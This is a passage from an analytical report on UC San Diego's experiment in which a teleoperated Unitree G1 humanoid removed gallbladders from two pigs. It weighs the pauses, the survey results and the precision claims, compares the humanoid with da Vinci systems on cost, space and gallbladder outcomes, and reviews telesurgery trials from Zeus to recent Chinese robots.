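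The published timings do not include the total length of either operation, but they set a minimum. The first operation had two major pauses of more than three minutes each, so at least 62 minutes passed between the start of the robot's work and the moment the gallbladder came free. The second had three such pauses, so the same stage took at least 41 minutes, or 44 if the sum of the steps is right. The true figures could be far higher, since a major pause has no upper limit. These minimums also exclude the time spent placing the ports, setting up the robot for the first time and closing the abdomen.

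The number of major pauses is also hard to reconcile with the number of deployments. Liang and colleagues write that moving or recalibrating the robot typically took at least three minutes, and that they counted each such interruption as a major pause. The second operation had four deployments and three major pauses, which fits if the first deployment was the initial set-up. The first operation had eight deployments but only two major pauses, instead of the expected seven.

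Several deployments may have happened during one long pause. Others may have lasted between one and three minutes, which fits neither category. If each of the seven had taken three minutes, they would have added 21 minutes, and the first operation would have lasted at least 77 minutes from the start of the robot's work. Start and finish times would have shown the actual length.

The minor pauses, for cleaning the camera or adjusting an instrument, are much less worrying. Assistants also do these tasks in ordinary keyhole surgery, and Liang and colleagues reasonably treat the pauses as normal.

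The researchers write that the long interruptions would have to improve before anyone used the system on patients. The surgeon stopped when the estimated position of a port had drifted too far, when the picture became poor, when an instrument behaved unexpectedly, or whenever stopping seemed wise. During a stop, the robot held the instruments still, and the team checked that the system worked before going on. It would be useful to know how often each reason applied, because an instrument that moves unexpectedly beside the bile duct is a safety problem, while a dirty lens is a nuisance in any keyhole operation.

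According to UC San Diego, Shanglei Liu pointed out that early specialised robots had the same trouble, and that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours, while one now takes 30 minutes. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the humanoid for being slow. But the specialised robots got faster over many years and had a fixed pivot at the port, so a free-standing robot may not improve in the same way.

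### What would have counted as failure

Surgeons call it a conversion when they give up the planned method and switch to ordinary keyhole surgery or a large incision. The team decided in advance that it would convert if any of three things happened:

- The pig's circulation became unstable.
- The surgeon could not continue safely because of a poor view or too little room to work.
- The robot's technical limits prevented a safe finish.

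None of these events happened, so Liang and colleagues report that the team completed both operations robotically. Setting the criteria beforehand was good practice because it stopped the team from redefining failure afterwards, but the criteria were forgiving. The last two depend on the judgement of surgeons who wanted the experiment to work, and none limits how long the operation could take or how many times the team could stop to move the robot. The hand clipping did not count as a conversion either, although the team was doing ordinary keyhole surgery for those few minutes.

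### The second humanoid

A second humanoid helped only briefly, during the first operation. UC San Diego's statement that two humanoids did one of the operations together is the most widely repeated mistake about the experiment.

The pictures probably encouraged the mistake. The university released a photograph of two humanoids standing side by side with instruments in their hands, and the paper includes a similar scene. The photograph shows part of an operation on a live pig, when one robot operated while the other assisted, but a reader could easily assume that they worked this way throughout.

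Oitzman repeated the university's version, as did Healthcare in Europe's reprint of the announcement, *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery*. The university may have meant only "another" by "a second successful surgery", but The Next Web took it as a sequence and went further, saying that the operations "escalated" from one robot to two. The team's own record shows the reverse order. Cockerill correctly reported that the team briefly brought in another robot.

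The distinction matters because Michael Yip wants robots to make up for missing staff on surgical teams. Two robots completing an operation with nobody at the bedside would have been real, if early, evidence that they could. Holding a camera and some tissue for a few minutes is much weaker evidence, and even then people were on hand to clean the lens, adjust the instruments and place the clips. The second humanoid also did not obviously save any labour, because both robots were teleoperated and somebody had to control it.

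### One surgeon at the console

Liang and colleagues used a single console surgeon, probably Ryan Broderick, to keep the two operations consistent. But *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026) reports that two surgeons controlled the robot. Shi may have combined the accounts that name Broderick with those that name Liu, or may have counted whoever controlled the second humanoid.

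A photograph caption is another clue that it was Broderick. Healthcare in Europe reprinted the announcement two days after the paper came out, with a caption naming Liu under what seems to be the university's picture of Broderick at the console. This caption and the university's misspell "gallbladder" in the same way, so one is almost certainly an edited version of the other. The most likely explanation is that the university first named Liu and then corrected its caption, while Healthcare in Europe kept the original.

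The two surgeons gave Cockerill similar accounts of the experience. Broderick said that the humanoid felt much like a commercial surgical robot, apart from a noticeable delay and the need to recalibrate. Liu compared it to the early days of robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, delayed signals and "a need for constant repositioning". There were twelve deployments in the two operations, which supports Liu's account.

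### What the people involved thought of it

After the operations, the team surveyed surgeons and trainees who had set up the robot, assisted at the bedside or worked at the console. Four people answered. Each rated only the jobs they had done, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Question | People answering | Effectiveness or quality | Readiness for clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up, placing ports and positioning the robot | 1 | 4 | 3 |
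| Inserting and attaching tools | 1 | 3 | not asked |
| Assisting at the bedside | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Comfort and ease of assisting | 2 | 3 | not asked |
| Operating from the console | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| How intuitive the console was | 1 | 4 | not asked |
| How faithfully the instruments followed the hands | 1 | 3 | not asked |
| Overall readiness | 4 | not asked | 2.5 |

With four respondents, and often just one, the survey cannot give a meaningful average and is better read as individual opinions. The most important opinion is that of the console surgeon, the only person who operated on the pigs through the robot. That surgeon gave 3 out of 5 for how faithfully the instruments followed the hands, and was evidently less impressed than Liang and colleagues, who write of "a level of instrument fidelity seldom observed in early-stage robotic systems".

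The respondents had worked on the experiment, and the console surgeon, if it was Broderick, was one of the three people who had the idea for it. They might be expected to score their own project generously, so their overall readiness score of 2.5 is stronger evidence of limited readiness than the same score from strangers would be.

In written comments that help explain the scores, respondents said that the robot could do the main steps and that dissection was smooth as long as the surgeon stayed within the robot's limits. But they said it had too little reach and strength, so the team had to keep moving it and the surgeon had to be more watchful than usual. They pointed out that this happened even in an operation confined to one small area. An operation across the whole abdomen would presumably need more repositioning.

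The robot also overheated at times. The comments do not identify the cause, but retraction is a plausible one. An electric motor draws current to hold a load even when nothing moves, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. The G1's small motors therefore work hard when it pulls steadily on tissue with its arms stretched out. If retraction is the cause, software alone will not fix the problem, and the robot will need stronger motors, better cooling or more frequent pauses.

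Respondents liked the robot's small size, the console and the way the software kept the instruments pivoting at the ports. Broderick told ABC News that the robot took up about as much room as a human assistant and "just fit into the space" that surgeons are used to. But the two people who assisted beside it rated the comfort and ease of doing so only 3 out of 5.

When asked what should be improved, the surgeons wanted more range of movement, quicker instrument changes and compatibility with standard laparoscopic instruments. The last request, like the missing clip applier, suggests that the robots could not use some standard instruments.

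These comments are hard to reconcile with some of what the surgeons told reporters. According to Cockerill, Broderick and Liu both said that the humanoid made surgery more precise and less tiring, as existing robots do. But Liang and colleagues, who include both surgeons, write that the limits on movement and force and the frequent recalibration increased the mental and practical burden of operating. Robotic surgery in general may well reduce fatigue, but no measurement from the pig operations suggests that this robot did.

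### How far two pigs can take the argument

The two successful operations showed that a robot with short, weak arms, a noticeable delay and no fixed pivot can dissect around a bile duct in a breathing animal, with a skilled surgeon in control and people standing by. Before July 2026, it was reasonable to doubt this. One success is enough to show that something is possible, so using more animals to answer the same question would have been hard to justify.

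Two operations are far too few to establish how reliably the robot works. A robot that could complete only half of all such operations would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. One of the two operations had bleeding and spilled bile, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the true rate of these complications. Cockerill's statement that the study shows humanoids "can be reliable aids in surgery" therefore goes too far.

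The pigs were also easier to operate on than most people who need this operation, whose gallbladders are usually painful or inflamed. Inflammation thickens the tissue and makes it stick to its surroundings, so the surgeon has to pull harder and the right layer is more difficult to find. Liang and colleagues do not describe any gallbladder disease in the pigs. Even so, the users thought the robot was too weak, and it would probably struggle more with a badly inflamed gallbladder.

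The reported results also end with the operation, but some of the most important complications of gallbladder surgery appear later. A clip can slip or a small duct can leak, and the bile may take days to make a patient ill. A dry liver bed at the end of an operation is a good sign, but it does not rule out these complications.

The lack of a comparison group is the weakness that would have been easiest to fix. Liang and colleagues call the console times efficient and the surgeon's work rapid, but they had no comparable operations to judge them against. The same surgeon could have removed gallbladders from similar pigs with a da Vinci, with the hand-held wristed instruments and with ordinary straight ones. The centre had the equipment, and the team had already compared several of these methods on training boards. Without such operations, nobody can tell how much the robot contributed, because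 an expert could probably have done the job well with almost any tool.

A proper comparison would need many more animals. For example, if operating times had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, researchers would need about 17 pigs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute difference. Using that many pigs would be hard to justify for a prototype that its makers intend to change. Three or four operations with each method would have been too few for a firm answer, but would have made the times of 32 and 56 minutes easier to interpret.

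### Whether the team was learning

The improvement from the first operation to the second is the most hopeful result. Every step was faster, the surgeon reached the critical view in 60% less time, and the number of deployments halved. One survey respondent also thought the system performed better the second time. The surgeon and engineers probably learned something from their first attempt.

But two operations cannot show how much of the change was due to learning. Even without learning, the second operation would have had an even chance of being faster. The second pig may have had less fat around its cystic duct. The assistant may have been a different person, and good retraction makes dissection much quicker. Some of the eight deployments in the first operation may have been for the second humanoid, which the team did not use again.

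Clipping provides a rough check because it was done by hand, not by the robot, and it was also 18% faster in the second operation. Something other than skill with the robot, such as easier anatomy or a better-rehearsed team, could therefore have sped up the whole operation. The time to free the gallbladder from the liver fell by 28%, which is not much more than the drop for clipping. The 60% drop in the time to reach the critical view is harder to explain this way and is better evidence of learning, though it is still a single comparison.

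The second operation was shorter, but it was also the one with the bleeding and the spilled bile. The faster pace may have contributed to these complications. The link could easily be coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the shorter time as an improvement in itself. Major pauses, the long interruptions that the team most wants to remove, also rose from two to three. A series of ten or twenty operations by several surgeons, with the full length of each one recorded, would show whether the times keep falling and whether complications become less common too.

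## Comparison with purpose-built surgical robots in hospitals

The pig operations showed that a humanoid can do much of a surgical robot's work, but a hospital would also need a reason to choose it over a purpose-built machine. The San Diego team argues that a humanoid costs less than a da Vinci, takes up less room, fits into ordinary operating rooms, uses ordinary tools, and can do other jobs between operations. Shanglei Liu adds that it is no less precise.

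### Price

The Unitree G1 humanoid has a far lower list price than the da Vinci surgical robot. In *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) reports that the G1 starts at 85,000 yuan, while the da Vinci costs $1.5 to 2.5 million, plus about $175,000 a year for maintenance. The Next Web gives about $13,500 for the basic G1 and more than $67,000 for one with dexterous hands. Even at $67,000, a hospital could buy at least 22 humanoids for the price of one da Vinci.

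Neither G1 price is quite right for the robot that operated on the pigs. The team's mounts held the instruments, so the robot did not need fingers, although The Next Web writes that surgery needs the dexterous hands. But the basic G1 has too few arm joints for this work, so the team almost certainly used the more expensive research version.

The robot was also only one part of the system. The hand controllers came from retired da Vinci hardware, and a hospital would have to buy or build an equivalent. It would also need the stereo camera, headset, mounts, a supply of wristed instruments and, for now, engineers in the operating room. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that humanoids' low price may partly reflect "differences in regulatory, liability, and commercialization pathways". A da Vinci's price helps pay for years of testing, regulatory approval and the risk of lawsuits. Nobody knows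 what a humanoid would cost once its manufacturer had taken on the same burdens.

Hospitals spend far more on consumable supplies than on the robots themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, Intuitive earned $685 million from systems, including leases, and $1.73 billion from instruments and accessories (Intuitive, 2026). The second figure includes supplies for Ion, the company's other robot, but the difference is still clear.

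*Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on gallbladder removal, cites an estimate of $3,568 in fixed costs for each robotic operation through a single cut. The robot accounted for about $1,038 of this and the service contract for $663. A humanoid that cost nothing and never needed servicing would therefore save about $1,700 per operation. Delays could easily cancel that saving. At an assumed $2,000 per hour of operating room time, 51 extra minutes would be enough.

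A cheap robot would still need disposable instruments. The hand-held tools used in the pig operations were single-use. The later adapter from the same laboratory lets a G1 carry da Vinci instruments, which perform better, but a hospital using it would have to buy them from Intuitive.

Purpose-built robots may become cheaper too. *From Hospitals to ASCs* (Bandyopadhyay, 2025) reports that Intuitive had sold 20 refurbished da Vinci Xi systems as hospitals traded them in for the newer model. The company is aiming these at day-surgery centres and countries where price matters most, which a cheap humanoid might also attract. A used Xi would be the fairest comparison on price, since the Xi clearly outperformed the humanoid on the training board.

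### Room at the table

The G1 humanoid's clearest advantage is that a hospital could move it between rooms, or to another town, far more easily than a specialised system. The G1 weighs about 35 kg. UC San Diego says specialised systems weigh about 1,800 pounds (820 kg) and that hospitals usually have to refit operating rooms for them.

A da Vinci's heavy base keeps it in place, whereas the G1 drifted on its feet and the team had to stop and recalibrate. Bolting the humanoid to a heavy stand would help, but it would lose some of the advantage of being lighter.

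How much floor space each system takes up also depends on what counts as the robot. Both need a console. A specialised system has three or four arms, so one can hold the camera, while a G1 has only two, so a person holds it. A second humanoid could replace that person, but it would take up more room and need someone to control it. Liang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid could reduce crowding at the table and give staff a clearer view, but they did not measure either. The two people who assisted beside the robot found the arrangement only moderately comfortable.

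The cost of refitting rooms is a weaker argument for humanoid robots at hospitals that have already refitted theirs. Intuitive (2025) counted 10,763 da Vinci systems in place by the end of September 2025. The argument is stronger for small or remote hospitals that have never had a surgical robot.

Those hospitals would have ordinary keyhole tools, but the G1 needed wristed instruments and purpose-made mounts. A hospital buying a G1 today would need new instruments, as it would with a da Vinci.

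### One robot for many jobs

The robot in the San Diego pig operations did not walk or fetch anything, and Cho and colleagues fastened theirs to a chair for the cadaver operation. The legs were therefore not useful in either experiment, and in the pig operations they were probably a source of error.

UC San Diego says that Surgie "can walk and perform most physical tasks a human can do", but the laboratory's own tests on mannequins had mixed results. Other teams have since had a G1 carry supplies and help around an operating table, so the idea of a humanoid doing varied work in an operating room is reasonable. But nobody has shown one robot both operating and assisting during the same procedure, and a robot cannot leave to fetch another instrument while it is holding two inside a patient.

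A humanoid could operate and fetch items at different times. Liang and colleagues argue that sharing one machine among several tasks would save money and storage space, especially in poorer hospitals. Sharing would matter most if the machine were expensive. If humanoids are as cheap as their supporters say, a hospital could buy one robot to operate and another to fetch, each designed for its job.

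A robot designed only for surgery would probably not have legs. Some manufacturers have already divided the large surgical robot into smaller units. The Versius, made by the British company CMR Surgical, has separate arms on small wheeled carts, so staff can bring in as many as they need. These arms are still purpose-built, but they partly address the complaint about bulk.

A closer alternative to the G1 would be a general-purpose robot arm on a weighted cart. Engineers have already used arms of this kind for keyhole surgery. The arm could reach further than the G1, and its base would not drift. Earlier systems held instruments made for robots, but there is no obvious reason an arm could not carry the San Diego mount and a hand-held tool.

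Liang and colleagues compared the humanoid system with a da Vinci and with surgeons' own hands. These comparisons show how well the whole system worked, but not whether its human shape helped. Testing a pair of ordinary robot arms with the same instruments, controllers and software would have shown that, but they did not do so. Until somebody does, the case for a humanoid at the operating table depends mostly on the other work it might do.

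Cho and colleagues argue more modestly that the humanoid's value lies in versatility rather than high precision, and they expect humanoids to complement surgical robots by working as assistants. A humanoid could stand where a human assistant stands now, while the surgeon operates by hand or with a da Vinci. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, gave Li a similar view, expecting humanoids to hold cameras and tissue under remote control in the near term and the technology to need at least five to ten years to enter the operating room.

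Assisting at the bedside is a more plausible use for the present robot, but Cho and colleagues mention three devices that already hold the camera steady there: SoloAssist, FreeHand and Maestro with ScoPilot. A humanoid that only held a camera would be a needlessly complicated replacement for them. To be worth having, it would also need to hand over instruments, adjust equipment and move between tasks, all without a second person at a console.

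### "Just as precise"

Liu told the university that a procedure with a teleoperated humanoid is "just as precise" as one with a surgical robot. Michael Yip, Liu's fellow senior author on the paper, told Oitzman that the humanoid "will not be as accurate as a da Vinci robot", but was accurate enough to complete the procedure.

The two statements could in principle both be true, because engineers call a machine precise if it repeats a movement closely and accurate if it makes the intended movement. The humanoid seems to have been more precise than accurate. In bench tests, its circles had a radial error of about 10 mm, but that error varied by only about 1 mm between trials. The team did not test a da Vinci the same way, so the result does not show that the two robots are equally precise, even in this sense.

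Liu is a surgeon and was probably talking about how well a person can operate. If so, the ring task partly supports the claim, but the peg-transfer results contradict it. The peg-transfer results matter more to a hospital because that test used a current commercial da Vinci. Li obscures this by mistakenly naming the old research kit as the winner.

The measurements fit Yip's account but not Liu's. "Accurate enough" is still a limited claim, because a surgeon watching the camera image can correct an instrument tip that moves too far, if there is time and the anatomy tolerates the error. A Unitree spokesperson was more cautious than either Yip or Liu, telling Li that if the report was true, the robot had "at least achieved the precision required to perform surgery on pigs".

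### The first robotic gallbladder removals

According to UC San Diego, Liu said the humanoid should get faster because the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours and one now takes 30 minutes. Liu's account differs considerably from what the surgeon who did the first robotic gallbladder removal remembers.

*My Experience Performing the First Telesurgical Procedure in the World* (Himpens, 2016) describes the removal of a gallbladder from a 52-year-old woman with gallstones in Dendermonde, Belgium, on 3 March 1997. The robot, called Mona, was a prototype of the da Vinci. Himpens sat at a console about ten yards from the patient while another surgeon, Guido Leman, stood at the bedside to hold the camera and step in if anything went wrong. The operation took 65 minutes and the patient recovered normally. Himpens's team removed another gallbladder with the robot the same day.

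Himpens does not say what the 65 minutes included, and setting up a prototype may have taken much longer. Liu may also have been thinking of another early operation. But six hours does not look typical of early gallbladder removals. In an early series of 25 patients, surgeons working through a computer took a median of 108 minutes overall, and setting up and removing the robotic arms took 18 minutes.

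This weakens the argument from history. Cutting the time from six hours to 30 minutes would be a twelvefold improvement, but cutting it from 65 minutes to 30 would be only about twofold. The humanoid's first operation took at least 62 minutes, not counting the initial set-up and closing the cuts. The 1997 prototype was probably faster, and it was used on a patient with gallbladder disease.

Liu's other comparison, that the first robotic surgery platform took several decades to reach live pigs, has the same problem. The physician Frederic Moll licensed the technology from NASA and the research institute SRI in 1995 and founded Intuitive. By early 1997, the company could show a Belgian ethics committee the results of substantial animal testing in the United States. Surgeons were using its technology to operate on people about two years after its founding.

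Work on the technology had started earlier, and Himpens was already following it in 1992. The total reaches "several decades" only if it includes much older research on remote-controlled machines. Counting the humanoid project the same way would add decades of research on humanoids to its nine months.

The San Diego system still lacks some features that purpose-built robots gained early on. Its division of labour resembles that of Mona, the March 1997 prototype, although Mona already had motor-driven wrists. Mona had two arms and needed a person to hold the camera. Its grasper was really a needle holder and was too sharp for general use. The hook's electrical insulation was poor, so the team covered the hook with the tip of a glove. In May 1998, Himpens's colleague Guy-Bernard Cadière operated with an improved version that had a third arm for the camera. Himpens writes that this made a surgeon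 at the bedside unnecessary.

Despite technical progress, most stomach and bowel surgeons still avoided the da Vinci robot for everyday work, Himpens wrote in 2016. The reasons were its bulk, its cost, the trouble of setting it up and a lack of clear evidence that it helped patients in most operations.

### What robots have done for gallbladder patients

Evidence on the da Vinci is still mixed for gallbladder removal, even though hospitals now use it far more often for that operation. The main worry is injury to the bile duct. Two recent studies favour the robot. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) summarises a study of Texas hospitals, and the American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) covers a study of the Mayo Clinic's hospitals.

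Studies of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, found the opposite. *Study*, a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, gives the results of one from 2026, and the American College of Surgeons' *Risk of Bile Duct Injury Is Significantly Higher in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (2025) covers another. OR Manager's *Study* (2025) reports no real difference in patients with acute gallbladder disease. The table lists these results from newest to oldest. The percentages for the last two studies with percentages come from Mukadam and colleagues.

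| Patients | Number | Bile duct injuries, robotic | Bile duct injuries, ordinary keyhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas inpatients, 2024 | 32,740 | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Mayo Clinic, 2014–2025 | 23,513 | 0.65% | 1.02% |
| Medicare, 2020–2023 | 379,970 | More than double the keyhole risk | No rate given |
| Acute cases with commercial insurance, 2016–2021 | Over 844,000 | About 0.38% | About 0.38% |
| Medicare, published in 2025 | 737,908 | Significantly higher | No rate given |
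| Medicare, 2010–2019 | 1,026,088 | 0.72% | 0.23% |

The Texas result is the newest but also one of the weakest. It is based on only 20 injuries, and the published rates imply that about three occurred with the robot and seventeen without it. Two or three more in the robotic group would have removed much of the difference. The study also counted only injuries that staff recognised before the patient went home, and many bile leaks appear later.

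The Mayo Clinic researchers analyzed 227 injuries. They adjusted for how inflamed the gallbladder was and how experienced the surgeon was, which most earlier researchers could not do properly. In acute inflammation, the odds of injury with the robot were 0.29 times those with ordinary keyhole tools, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.07 to 0.78. The overall injury rates look high, probably because the researchers' classification also counts leaks from small ducts.

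None of these researchers assigned patients to a method at random. Surgeons chose the method, which can bias the results. Saving the robot for difficult gallbladders can make it look more dangerous than it is, and practising with it on easy ones can make it look safer. The University of Michigan's *Bile duct injury rates higher from robotic assisted cholecystectomy* describes how researchers tried to correct for this in the Medicare study published in 2025. They sorted patients by risk and found more injuries with the robot in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. This only partly solves the problem, because insurance records do not show how inflamed a gallbladder was.

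Surgeons' inexperience with the robot may also explain the bad results. SAGES (2025), the society behind the peg-transfer test, says that ordinary keyhole surgery also raised concern about bile duct injuries when it was introduced, and that training later brought the rate below that of open surgery. Surgeons using robots may be going through the same process. But the newer Medicare study covers 2020 to 2023, when the da Vinci was no longer new, and the risk was still more than double. The robot's share of gallbladder removals rose from 9.2% to 22.4% during those years, so many of the surgeons may have been new to it.

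Intuitive employees co-wrote *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy* (Abou Assali, Li and colleagues, 2025), and its data came from the company's own database. This commercial interest does not make the work wrong, but independent studies deserve more weight.

The results agree better on conversions to a large incision. Mukadam and colleagues report that the odds of conversion in large national databases are about half as high with the robot, while the operation takes roughly 8 to 12 minutes longer. They conclude that the evidence does not support using robots routinely for uncomplicated gallbladders. *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) summarises a study of surgeons skilled in both methods. The robot reduced conversions and serious complications mainly in difficult cases and heavier patients, and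 leaner patients with easier cases did not benefit.

The extra cost is easier to justify in difficult cases too. A study of 14 hospitals found that disposable items cost a median of $534 for an ordinary keyhole operation and $1,309 for a robotic one, according to the American College of Surgeons. Danford (2025) reports an average difference of $778 in the same study and a cost of about $93,000 for each conversion prevented. That works out to about one conversion prevented in every 120 operations. But epocrates reports that total costs for complex planned operations were nearly equal once researchers included later care, because patients who had ordinary keyhole surgery more often needed further procedures.

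These findings suggest that purpose-built robots help most when the gallbladder is badly inflamed or the patient is heavy. In those cases, surgeons need more reach and a stronger pull, which the G1 can't provide. In easy cases, the G1 competes with ordinary keyhole surgery, which gets results as good as a da Vinci's without a robot.

Proving that a humanoid is as safe would also take thousands of patients. If ordinary surgery injures the bile duct in 0.5% of cases, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could spot problems earlier by tracking conversions, operating times and bleeding, but good results on those measures would not rule out a higher risk of bile duct injury.

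## Trials of surgery at a distance

One of the San Diego team's main arguments for humanoid robots is that they could widen access to surgery. Michael Yip points to a shortage of surgeons, and UC San Diego's announcement suggests using the robots in rural areas, on battlefields, in search and rescue, and in space. The pig operations did not test surgery at a distance, because the surgeon sat beside the operating table. The evidence on telesurgery, in which surgeon and patient are in different places, comes from purpose-built robots.

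### New York to Strasbourg

On 7 September 2001, surgeons in Manhattan removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, France, using a robot called Zeus. The surgeons worked from a telecommunications company's office because most hospitals lacked the high-speed fibre-optic connection the operation needed, according to *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002).

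The team had rehearsed the whole arrangement on six pigs over the previous year, before anyone tried it on a person, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). The surgeons were in New York and the pigs in France each time.

The operation took 54 minutes, including about ten spent changing instruments. Setting up the robot and placing the ports took another 16 minutes. The patient went home after 48 hours and recovered without complications.

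The surgeons in New York dissected the cystic duct and artery and freed the gallbladder. The team in Strasbourg inflated the abdomen, placed the ports, exposed the tissue, applied the clips and removed the gallbladder. People at the bedside in San Diego did much the same jobs as the Strasbourg team 25 years later.

Marescaux and colleagues reported a constant delay of 155 milliseconds (ms) from the surgeon's hand movement until the robot had moved and the picture had appeared on the surgeon's screen. The San Diego team measured 156 ms on the bench, with the operator and the humanoid in one place, but that figure leaves out the time the picture takes to appear, so the humanoid's full delay would be longer.

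Even then, distance caused only part of the delay. Light takes about 70 ms to make the 14,000 km round trip through glass fibre, and coding and decoding the video probably took up most of the remaining time.

### A service for a rural hospital

In February 2003, surgeons in Canada began using Zeus to link a teaching hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, with a community hospital in North Bay, 400 km to the north. *Establishment of the World's First Telerobotic Remote Surgical Service* (Anvari, McKinley and Stein, 2005) covers the first 21 patients. Thirteen had an operation for acid reflux, six had part of the bowel removed and two had a hernia repaired.

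There were no serious complications during surgery. The robot's grasper tore the outer layer of the bowel in two patients, both times in a section that the surgeons were about to remove. The main line failed briefly in one operation, and the Hamilton surgeon switched to a backup line in less than a second.

The total delay was 135 to 140 ms, and the network accounted for only 14 ms of it. Compressing and decompressing the video took up the rest. The surgeon noticed the delay but adapted to it, and could both dissect and stitch.

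This is still one of the best examples of telesurgery improving access, partly because its aim was modest. North Bay already had a keyhole surgeon, who had learned some advanced techniques on short courses but had not completed a fellowship. The two surgeons shared the work, and in half of the reflux operations the local surgeon did most of the dissection and stitching while the Hamilton surgeon assisted. In one bowel operation, the position of the robot's arms made the instruments seem to move the wrong way, so the local surgeon finished by hand with advice from the Hamilton surgeon.

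Anvari and colleagues planned to connect eight teaching hospitals with 32 rural communities within three years. But *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* reports that such projects stopped in the mid-2000s, and lists high network costs, delay and a lack of public readiness among the reasons. *Opportunities and Barriers to Rural Telerobotic Surgical Health Care in 2021*, the report of a University of Washington workshop held that year, still found little beyond isolated demonstrations and one small series of patients.

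### The return of telesurgery

Most of the recent evidence comes from two Chinese-made robots, the Edge MP1000 and the Toumai, which are built much like a da Vinci but can also work over a long-distance network. Surgeons have mainly used them to remove cancerous prostates and kidney tumours.

*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports operations on 18 patients between four cities, all completed remotely. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) describes five operations on patients in Kuwait by a surgeon in Shanghai. The largest of the three studies, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial.

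| Study | Remote patients | Distance | Average round-trip delay | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai and colleagues | 18 | 450–2,200 km | 17–53 ms | Four, all minor |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms | One heart attack |
| Aldousari and colleagues | 5 | 6,935 km | 160–181 ms | None |

The complications are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues list only the more serious ones. The heart attack was not directly related to the surgery.

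Surgeons have also operated over longer routes. On 14 June 2025, Vipul Patel in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Luanda, Angola, in about 90 minutes. MicroPort (2025), whose subsidiary makes the Toumai, puts the network path at 17,000 km each way.

Some of these operations show that surgeons can operate from far away, but not that anyone gained access to a surgeon. The Kuwaiti patients' own urologist travelled to the robot maker's headquarters in Shanghai to operate on them. The hospital in Kuwait had already done more than 2,000 robotic operations on urology patients and had a da Vinci Xi in reserve. Bela reports that Zhang Xu, head of urology at a military hospital in Beijing, went to Rome to operate on a patient in Beijing.

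### The randomised trial

Wang and colleagues' trial is the first to assign patients at random to remote or local robotic surgery. It ran at five Chinese hospitals from December 2023 to June 2024 and enrolled 72 patients. Nine withdrew, mostly because they distrusted the Chinese robot or the remote method, and most of these chose a da Vinci robot instead. Of the 63 who remained, 32 had remote surgery and 31 had the same kinds of operation with the surgeon in the same hospital.

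An operation counted as a success if the surgeon completed the planned steps without changing method or causing obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, and if no fault forced a postponement. Handing over to the local surgeon counted as a failure. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure was an operation postponed because equipment had crushed a cable before the patient was ready for the anaesthetic. The team operated successfully three days later.

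The trial was designed to show that remote surgery was not much worse, which the researchers defined beforehand as a success rate no more than ten percentage points lower. They estimated that the rate was two points higher for remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from three points lower to 15 points higher, so remote surgery met that standard.

Ten percentage points is a generous margin. One extra failure in every ten operations could be acceptable if another surgeon could take over at a console in the room, but not otherwise. The number of patients was also small. Even with no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%.

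Two secondary results look too good. Surgeons reported a much lower workload when operating remotely (median score 29, compared with 48), and remote patients were less likely to have cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue (3% compared with 16%). There is no obvious reason why operating remotely would improve either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workload scores were biased because the surgeons knew which method they were using, and that the difference in cancer cells could be due to chance. The surgical teams also judged the success of their own operations, although they used fixed criteria and kept the videos. The authors include staff of Shenzhen Edge Medical, which makes the robot.

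The trial is still good evidence that an expert can operate over 1,000 to 2,800 km of dedicated line about as well as in person. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. However, the trial doesn't show that telesurgery helps places without surgeons. Twelve of the 32 remote patients were in Beijing, and surgeons in smaller cities operated on them.

### Approvals

China's regulator has approved the Toumai for remote use in all surgical departments, according to Fineline Cube's *MicroPort MedBot Gains NMPA Clearance for Toumai’s Remote Surgery Across Departments*. By June 2026, the remote system was approved in 13 countries, including China and Brazil (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Lula tries Shanghai-made robot in simulated remote surgery* (2026)). TechRadar's *Remote surgery goes mainstream* reports that the European Union has also approved it, after a surgeon in London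 used it on a patient in Gibraltar, 1,500 miles (about 2,400 km) away.

The Indian-made SSi Mantra has approval for telesurgery in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. MedTech Dive reports that surgeons have used it for more than 150 remote operations, including stomach bypasses and heart procedures. That is more patients than in the three studies above combined, but a count of operations without their results is little evidence about safety.

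The US Food and Drug Administration granted a clinical trial exemption for the Orlando operation, according to AdventHealth, Patel's hospital group. Such an exemption lets researchers use a device on people in a study but does not approve it for routine care.

All these decisions concern purpose-built surgical robots. The decisions make telesurgery more familiar to regulators, but a humanoid's maker would still have to show that the humanoid was safe.

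### How delay does harm

A surgeon at a console always sees a delayed image, so the instrument can overshoot its target. An instrument moving at 20 mm per second can overshoot by 6 mm when the total delay is 300 ms, about twice the overshoot that the humanoid's own delay causes.

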